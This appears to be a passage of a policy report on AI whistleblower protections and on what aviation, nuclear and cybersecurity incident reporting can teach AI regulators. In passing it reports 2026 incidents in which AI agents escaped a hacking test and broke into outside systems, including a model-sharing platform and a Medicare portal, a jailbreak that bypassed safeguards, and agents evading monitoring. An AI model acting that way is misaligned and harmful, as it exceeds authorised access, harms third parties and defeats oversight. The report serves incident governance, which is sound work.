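Employees who report to the SEC have further rights under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. They can recover double their lost pay if the employer retaliates, and they may receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from hindering a person who wants to contact the SEC about a possible violation, including through a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies, which is why OpenAI whistleblowers could complain to the SEC about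 the company's agreements in 2024.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors at any company, whatever the size of its models. They could report two kinds of problem:

- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology
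- an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill sets no minimum number of casualties. It would cover an engineer who found poorly secured model weights before anyone stole them. She could report the problem to a superior, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general or any member of Congress.

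If her employer retaliated, she would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if it hadn't decided within 180 days. The burden of proof would be split as in California. If she won, she could get her job back and receive double her lost pay, plus damages. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

The bill gives employees six years or more to sue, but they must first complain to the Labor Department, and they may have only 90 days to do so. That is the limit in the aviation whistleblower law from which the bill borrows its complaint procedure. An employee who waited a year might already have missed the first deadline.

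The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

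In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but any senator can stop it by objecting. Senator Rand Paul had blocked another bill this way that month, which would have required AI kill switches, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

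Grassley's attempt also failed, and his bill was still pending on 5 November. The defence bill is probably its best chance of passing before the current Congress ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers trying to attach several chip export measures to the same bill, so the amendment competes with them.

### What supporters want to change

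Gitau and colleagues support the bill but would remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". With those words, an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that her company had handled it badly. The company could claim that almost any response, such as a meeting or an extra test, was appropriate. The wording also fits badly with a first warning to a manager, because the company has hardly had a chance to respond.

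They would also extend the bill to violations of state AI laws and to outside evaluators. An evaluator might find that a developer had published only its favourable test results. She works for a separate organisation, often one the developer doesn't pay, so the bill might not protect her if the developer retaliated by ending her access or pressing her employer to remove her.

Another proposal concerns whether lost pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Doubling a year's lost pay would give that engineer about $557,000 if a court excluded equity, or about $1.1 million if it included it. Courts haven't settled the question, and senior staff, who often know the most, have the most equity to lose.

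Many AI researchers also depend on their employer for a visa and could have to leave the country long before they won a case. Gitau and colleagues want the government to let these researchers stay and work while their complaints are pending.

They would also ban contracts that discourage reporting, as Rule 21F-17 does for reports to the SEC. The bill already makes such contracts unenforceable against a protected report, but a recent dispute in Britain shows why that may not be enough. British law cancels any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a warning about a danger to health or safety. Yet some Google DeepMind researchers there had contracts that barred them from ever criticising Google.

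One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable but feared it would silence colleagues anyway, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. On 30 October 2026 a Google executive told staff the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has since removed the lifelong restriction for new employees, but existing contracts haven't changed.

Transparency International U.S. (2025) supports the bill but warns that it needs meaningful AI laws to support it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, employees would have far fewer violations to report. The bill would still cover reports of dangers, so the wording of that provision is even more important.

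### Objections to wider protection

An employee may need to reveal trade secrets to explain a danger. For example, if she warned a regulator that a model is hard to monitor, she might disclose its design, which would be very valuable to competitors.

Federal law protects someone who gives a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't clearly protect an employee who hands over a design that is dangerous but legal. Grassley's bill covers only "lawful" acts, so the company could argue that it doesn't cover handing over the design. Congress could help both employees and companies by stating what an employee may hand over and how the recipient must protect it.

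National security raises a similar problem. A report might contain a working jailbreak or instructions for making a pathogen. The bill would let an employee send it to any of 535 members of Congress, and not all of their offices can keep it safe. The word "lawful" would probably exclude illegal leaks of classified information, but much of the dangerous material inside AI companies isn't classified. The bill could name a secure office, such as CAISSI, to receive the technical details and still let employees tell Congress that a problem exists.

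Employers may also face weak claims. Someone who expects to lose her job could file a safety report and then call the dismissal retaliation. Once she showed that the report had probably contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to meet the higher standard of proof.

This objection is more persuasive against one of the proposed changes than against the bill itself. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California law already does. The company could rebut the presumption, for example with a list of planned layoffs that predates the report, but a small company with poor records might struggle to do so. Without the presumption, the employee must offer at least some evidence that she was punished because of the report. In either case, she must have reasonably believed what she reported.

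### One warning to four recipients

Suppose a biologist on the safety team of a listed developer in San Francisco finds that its next model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company plans to release the model in two weeks with safeguards she considers inadequate. As far as she knows, the release would break no US law. She tells her manager, then California's attorney general, then a non-profit evaluator and finally a newspaper.

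The table shows whether each law would protect her for each report. In the last column, she works in the EU and goes to the AI Office instead of the attorney general.

| Recipient | SB 53 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Only if she suspects fraud on investors or a breach of SEC rules | Probably | Yes, if she suspects a breach of the AI Act |
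| Attorney general or AI Office | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes, on the same condition |
| Non-profit evaluator | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Newspaper | No | No | No | Yes, in limited circumstances |

SB 53 protects her until she goes to the evaluator, because her job makes her a covered employee and help with a biological weapon can be a catastrophic risk. If she worked on the product team, she would be unprotected from the first step unless she could show that the company was also breaking a law, for example by ignoring its published safety framework.

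The attorney general may not be able to do much with an employee's report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the office has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and that it needs access to specialist expertise. A non-profit evaluator might be able to test the model and say within days whether the employee was right, but SB 53 doesn't protect employees who ask an evaluator to do this.

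An employee's company might allow her to talk to an embedded evaluator. This would help her argue that she had broken no rule, but it wouldn't add the evaluator to the law's list of recipients. Losing her job over such contact is a realistic risk, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whose contacts with outside safety organisations were disputed.

**Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act,** her protection ends even sooner, because the act doesn't list state attorneys general among those she can report to. It wouldn't cover her report to the newspaper either. In 2011, in *Tides v. Boeing*, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after speaking to a reporter.

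The federal bill would probably protect an employee who raises a concern with her manager, although the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" leaves some doubt. It also covers reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", which could include a state attorney general. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name state attorneys general, which would make clear that reports to them are covered.

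Going to the newspaper wouldn't cancel her protection for the earlier reports. If the company dismissed her the next day, she could still argue that it was punishing her for reporting to the attorney general. But the company could say that it would have dismissed anyone who gave confidential test results to a journalist, and a court might well believe it.

Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that the law should protect a warning regardless of the channel used. This is persuasive if the biologist tells the newspaper only that the company is about to release a dangerous model, but much less so if she also hands over the instructions for making the virus. Gitau and colleagues propose a rule closer to the EU's. It would protect employees who go public if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent.

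**In the EU,** an employee could lose legal protection by privately asking an evaluator to check her results, then regain it by going to a newspaper. The private conversation probably falls outside the EU Whistleblower Directive because it is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public. If the model's release were two weeks away, however, she might reasonably claim an imminent danger, which would bring her disclosure to the newspaper under the directive's protection.

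## Incident reporting in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity

Aviation and nuclear power have had formal reporting systems for about half a century. The United States has been building one for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure since 2022. All three deal with problems that the AI industry faced in 2026, such as late notices, fear of punishment and warnings that never reached the people who needed them. They have also failed in ways that AI regulators could easily repeat.

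### Accident notices and the origin of NASA's system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents but doesn't regulate airlines. Federal regulations published on eCFR require American aircraft operators to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a flight control failure. The regulations also require operators to file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but only on request for a serious incident.

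These notices cover the worst events. They would not have prevented the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

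The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA to handle the reports because NASA had no power to punish the people who sent them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

### How the confidential system works

Anybody can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and passengers. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip as proof of filing and destroys the original report.

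Suppose a pilot accidentally flies into restricted airspace and reports it. The FAA can't use her report against her, but it may learn of the mistake from radar. It could then find that she broke the rules. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified to fly.
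- The FAA hasn't found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The system does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to submit reports about them, and it forwards any it receives to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million. Analysts put every report into a broad category but fully analyse only some. When a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

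After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA says its reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. These examples are good evidence that reporting leads to fixes, though NASA calls the number of accidents it has prevented "unknowable".

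The reports are also a poor measure of how common a danger is. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that nobody verifies them. NASA adds that near-collisions may look more common in one area only because pilots there know more about the reporting system. A rise in reports may therefore mean that flying has become more dangerous, or just that more people are willing to report.

### Warnings that nobody used

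On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Earlier close encounters had given plenty of warning. In flight data from January 2018 to February 2025, the NTSB found 4,067 occasions when an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other, including 348 when they came within 500 feet (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The NTSB had earlier counted 15,214 close encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, using a different definition (Michigan Public, 2025).

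The FAA was supposed to review the helicopter routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had. The FAA also hadn't analysed the data sufficiently or acted on concerns from local controllers, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Some warnings may never have been recorded. At an NTSB hearing covered in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the board heard that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad.

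NASA could not have closed the helicopter route, because it can only pass on warnings. The FAA could have, but it also ran the control tower and would have had to find fault with its own operation. An AI reporting office could collect thousands of reports of near misses and fail in the same way unless someone is responsible for looking for patterns and has the authority to act on them.

### Reactor operators' notices

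US reactor operators report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), mainly under two rules, 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73. An executive order of May 2025 told the commission to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so the details may change. The long-standing deadlines are:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The operator declares an emergency | Phone the NRC right after telling state and local authorities, and within 1 hour |
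| An unplanned trip of the system that shuts down a running reactor | Phone within 4 hours |
| A serious weakness in a safety barrier, or a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working | Phone within 8 hours |
| Most significant events | Written report within 60 days |

The eight-hour rule covers some near misses. If a test shows that an emergency cooling system wouldn't have worked, the operator may have to phone the NRC even though nobody needed the system. The written report explains the cause, the possible consequences, the repairs and any similar past events. The NRC publishes most of these notices and reports. Operators often retract a notice after deciding that the event didn't qualify.

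Workers can also go directly to the NRC, without telling their employer, by calling a hotline or speaking to the inspectors it stations at every plant. Employers must display a notice about these rights, and federal law forbids retaliation. This protection covers a contractor's welder as well as the plant's safety engineers, whereas California's AI law protects warnings about dangers that break no law only if they come from employees with certain safety duties.

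The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed that reporting an incident isn't enough if nobody passes the lesson on to other plants. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led operators to cut back emergency cooling, though they recovered in time. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors urged the company to warn other plants, but it still hadn't when a similar sequence partly melted the Three Mile Island reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then created an office to analyse operating experience, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share lessons between plants.

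The new arrangements helped prevent a possible disaster. In 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina reported cracks at the top of a reactor, and the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs. The following year, workers at one of these plants, Davis-Besse, found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a metal lining less than a centimetre thick was left to hold in the pressure.

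The owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had put off an inspection and given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission false information about earlier ones. It later agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The reporting duty worked at Oconee, where the operator was honest, but only a physical inspection revealed the truth at Davis-Besse.

### Cyber incidents and the 2022 law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in fields such as energy, banking and healthcare to report serious cyberattacks to CISA. They must report an attack within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA has to define which companies and attacks the law covers, and the duty to report begins only when its final rule takes effect. It published a proposed rule in April 2024, estimating that more than 300,000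 organisations would be covered. In 2025 it postponed the final rule from October of that year to May 2026.

The law protects companies that report. Regulators can't base an enforcement action solely on what a company reports to CISA, and opponents in a lawsuit can't obtain the report or use it as evidence. CISA can subpoena a company that it believes hasn't reported an incident. The protections don't cover what the company hands over in response, which gives companies a good reason to report before CISA asks.

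If the 2022 law had covered Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face would have had to report the break-in, but OpenAI would not. The law puts the duty on the victim because a criminal hacker is unlikely to report himself. An AI developer, however, can identify its own agent, has the logs and may know about the break-in before the victim does. Extending the law to AI companies without changing who must report would make them report attacks on themselves but not attacks their agents carry out.

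Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumers made 10.1% fewer identity theft complaints on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report these breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

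Many victims of cyberattacks still don't report them. After the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware gang, the bureau's director said in January 2023 that only about 20% of the gang's victims had contacted law enforcement. Companies that want to report face a confusing set of rules. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal cyber reporting requirements across 22 agencies.

### What AI researchers take from other industries

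Wei and Heim's 2025 study is the broadest comparison. They reviewed research on nine US industries: aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, pesticides, dams, rail and workplace safety. They then classified the reporting systems by seven features:

- whether the purpose is to learn or to hold someone accountable
- who sends and who receives reports
- whether the reports concern safety, security or people's rights
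- how close an event must come to causing harm
- whether reporting is mandatory
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what the recipient does next.

They suggest requiring reports of severe harm, with a quick first notice that the company can correct later, and offering voluntary channels for near misses. Different groups may need different channels; the FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for aviation workers. Governments should also decide in advance how they and the courts may use a report.

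Wei and Heim looked for common practices in industries that already had strong reporting systems, but didn't measure whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Their rail example shows that a copy of a successful system may not work as well. NASA runs a confidential reporting programme for railways, modelled on its aviation programme. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined it by 2022, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective.

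NASA's aviation incident reporting system would probably not suit AI. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. The industry also has almost no trade unions, which in aviation help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

Ortega (2025) makes a more forceful proposal in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Ortega, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, compares AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research because an accident in any of them could quickly kill thousands of people. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. The developer would have to report an incident to a government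 agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could investigate and require every relevant developer to improve its defences.

Suppose Anthropic had claimed in such a document that Fable 5 couldn't help a technically skilled person without security training find and exploit software flaws. Amazon's jailbreak would probably have weakened that claim, so Anthropic would have had to report it within a day of hearing from Amazon. Officials would also have had a written claim to compare with Amazon's evidence.

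However, a developer could reduce its reporting duty by making fewer or vaguer claims, so the agency would need to approve the document first. Ortega's proposal also focuses on models after public release, which would leave out the Hugging Face break-in and most other control incidents of 2026. The comparison of death tolls shows why AI reporting might matter, but it doesn't show that rules designed for reactors would work for AI.

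Other researchers draw narrower lessons. In a September 2026 brief, GovAI proposes making near-miss reports mandatory, whereas a proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports only of severe events. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and create independent investigators, as aviation has done. *Beyond Training* also concludes that aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals each offer useful elements, but none is a complete model for AI.

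### Separating learning from punishment

No government office that receives AI reports is as separate from enforcement as NASA is in aviation. The EU's AI Office both receives reports and imposes fines. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Fable 5 offline. California formally separates the two jobs, with a disaster agency receiving reports and the attorney general bringing lawsuits, but the agency may share reports with other state bodies.

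The agency that collects incident reports doesn't have to be completely separate from the one that punishes companies. The NRC receives reports from reactor operators and can also fine those operators. But it has its own inspectors at every plant, so an operator that hides an event runs a serious risk of being caught. AI regulators have no similar inspectors. METR's staff at Anthropic come closest, but they don't work for a regulator. A regulator without inspectors depends much more on what companies volunteer, so it has a stronger reason to leave punishment to another body.

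The FAA's waiver also wouldn't address AI engineers' main fear, which is being dismissed by their employers. It matters to pilots because the FAA can suspend their licences, but AI engineers have no such licence. The waiver wouldn't prevent the lawsuits that employers worry about either. Engineers need protection from retaliation, and companies need limits on how others may use their reports, which federal officials discussed in November 2026.

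The clean-record condition would also fit AI companies poorly. If the FAA finds that one pilot broke the rules, she loses the waiver for five years, but hundreds of thousands of other pilots keep theirs. If a regulator applied the same condition to the five or six leading AI developers, a few enforcement cases could leave almost none of them with a reason to report. It would make more sense to withdraw protection from developers that repeat the same kind of failure without fixing it.

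### Near misses

Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near misses in healthcare may be up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI create simple reporting channels, protect people who raise concerns and turn what they learn into new tests and instructions.

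The hacking tests of 2026 look like a repeat of TWA 514. In tests involving the security firm Irregular, Claude got into an outside company's system in April, and Gemini did the same in May. A warning in April might have protected the companies whose systems Gemini entered.

An AI company has to look for its near misses before it can report them, and having a reporting form doesn't ensure that it will look. The airline crew in 1974 knew at once that they had nearly hit a mountain, but Anthropic didn't discover the April intrusion until July, so it couldn't have reported it in time.

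Software can help with this, but it can also produce too many reports. A pilot has to decide whether an event is worth spending 20 minutes on a report, which filters out many trivial ones. A monitoring program can flag every action it blocks. If a company runs a million agent tasks a day and blocks one in a thousand, it could send the government 1,000 "near misses" a day from that source alone. NASA's analysts receive roughly 400 reports per working day from all of American aviation. AI companies would have to group similar events and report one example from each group, with the number of times it happened.

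Automatic detection won't find every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

A near miss in AI can be more informative than one in aviation, because a developer can run the same model on the same task a thousand times and measure how often it misbehaves, while investigators can't recreate the exact conditions in which a tired pilot made a mistake. The developer also has a record of every command. Explaining why the model acted as it did is harder. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) borrows from the study of human error and traces each incident back through a chain of causes, including the agent's training and design and the conditions it encountered. A report that only lists the agent's commands would leave out much of that chain.

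### Deadlines in hours

Reactor alarms alert operators almost immediately, so a four-hour reporting deadline covers nearly the whole delay between an event and its report. AI developers often learn of an incident weeks after it happens. Philadelphia police waited 81 days to hear about Anthropic's false tip, and even a deadline of one hour from discovery would have shortened that wait by only nine days.

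The FAA's wording offers a partial solution, because the pilot's 10 days run from when she knew "or should have been aware" of the violation. Under a similar rule, a company that had the logs but never read them could miss its deadline. To make the start of the period clear, regulators would have to say how often a careful company checks its logs.

Nuclear power's two-stage reports transfer more easily to AI. Under a similar system, OpenAI would have phoned Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, instead of emailing on 10 September, and sent a full explanation by 11 October. The NRC also addresses the worry that short deadlines produce unreliable reports by letting operators retract a notice that turns out to be wrong. An AI regulator could do the same, provided it doesn't treat every retraction as a sign of incompetence.

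### A single recipient

A nuclear reactor operator reports incidents by phoning one NRC operations centre, which is staffed day and night. From January 2027, an AI developer may need to report a single event to offices in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels, and federal guidance also encourages it to tell CAISSI and the NSA. If each authority writes its own form, AI incident reporting could become as fragmented as cybersecurity reporting.

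The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a good model for avoiding the problem. It takes reports of events such as oil spills and railway accidents, then forwards each one to the agencies responsible. An AI version could let a company send one report while states kept their own laws. It would also help victims, who may not know which office deals with a rogue agent.

Ordinary customers probably wouldn't report problems directly to a government agency. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. Cloud providers and app makers would therefore have to pass on serious reports from their customers.

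A single office is also valuable because it can compare reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every reporting duty it examined requires an organisation to report only on what it controls, and that none requires anyone to combine reports from different companies. Irregular worked for several developers and could see that their breaches were connected, but a regulator reading Anthropic's report alone could not have known that Google had the same problem.

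### Anonymity among a few developers

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of others. If it removes the airline, date and flight number from a report about a missed altitude, readers can still learn how the mistake happened. But if an AI report described agents that escaped a hacking test and broke into a public platform for sharing models, people in the industry would recognize OpenAI and Hugging Face, even with the names removed. Removing enough detail to disguise the companies would also remove most of what readers could learn from the report.

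Employees can also be identified by what they report. If only eight people work on a company's monitoring system, a report about a flaw in it probably came from one of them. NASA's practice of destroying the reporter's details would protect an employee from a leak, but not from a manager who recognises the description.

Nuclear power is the better model for AI companies, because its reporting doesn't depend on anonymity. The United States has fewer than 100 operating reactors, and the NRC publishes the plant's name with each event. Operators share more sensitive lessons through their industry institute, which keeps its assessments of individual plants confidential. Operators have a strong reason to cooperate, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They also compete less directly than AI developers do. OpenAI, for example, might gain customers from an embarrassing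 incident at Anthropic, at least in the short term.

An AI reporting office could keep a company's name confidential when an incident affected nobody outside the company, and could publish lessons in batches after several companies had reported similar events. Employees who report incidents would need legal protection that applies even if others guess who they are.

### Reports that could help an attacker

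Wei and Heim distinguish safety hazards, which people need to hear about to learn from them, from security flaws, where spreading the details can cause harm. NASA can put a pilot's account of a confusing runway sign in a public database because it is of little use to a criminal, but a jailbreak report may contain the exact words that make a model help with an attack. Many AI incidents involve both a hazard and a flaw. For example, an account of how an agent escaped its test environment may also tell a hacker which software flaw to use.

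Such details are not automatically safe in a government database. In January 2024, intruders got into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken the data, but it warned those who might be affected.

Companies could split each report in two. The first part would give the type and time of the event, the model involved and who might be in danger, and could go quickly to many recipients. The second would contain the prompts or attack code and go only to the people who have to reproduce or fix the problem. They may not need to keep it afterwards.

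Other developers learn more slowly when they can't see the prompt, because they can't test their own models against it. The reporting office could run the test for them and tell each company only whether its model failed.

### Reporting without an agreed measure of severity

Nuclear power has an international scale from 0 to 7 for rating events, while AI has only draft scales, which cover jailbreaks used for hacking. Even ratings on the nuclear scale aren't reliable at the start of a crisis. Japanese authorities first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then raised it to 5 and, a month after the accident began, to 7.

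Reactor operators don't have to settle that number before they phone the NRC, and aircraft operators don't rate a failure of the flight controls before they notify the NTSB. Both industries rely heavily on lists of events that people can recognise. AI regulators could write a similar list for control incidents:

- an agent entered a system whose owner hadn't given permission
- an agent used a password that nobody had given it
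- an agent switched off or evaded its monitoring
- someone copied a model's weights without authorisation.

Such a list would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions without anyone having to estimate deaths or damage. It would also produce some trivial reports, but a person could filter them out afterwards.

Counting incidents would still be difficult. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The 20 false visa applications of 2026 could count as one incident caused by one faulty test, or as 20 incidents. A company's yearly total could look alarming or harmless depending on the method, so annual figures should give both the number of causes and the number of failures from each.

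A list of recognisable events works less well for findings about what a model can do. A rule could require a report whenever someone bypasses a safeguard against serious misuse, but the recipient would still have to run further tests to decide how dangerous the result was, as with Amazon's jailbreak.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball et al., 2026) found no working criteria for when a country should take an AI incident to other governments, and proposes a common set. OpenAI's agent entered another country's government system when it entered the Medicare portal. Even a simple rule requiring same-day notice to that country's cybersecurity agency in such cases would have helped.
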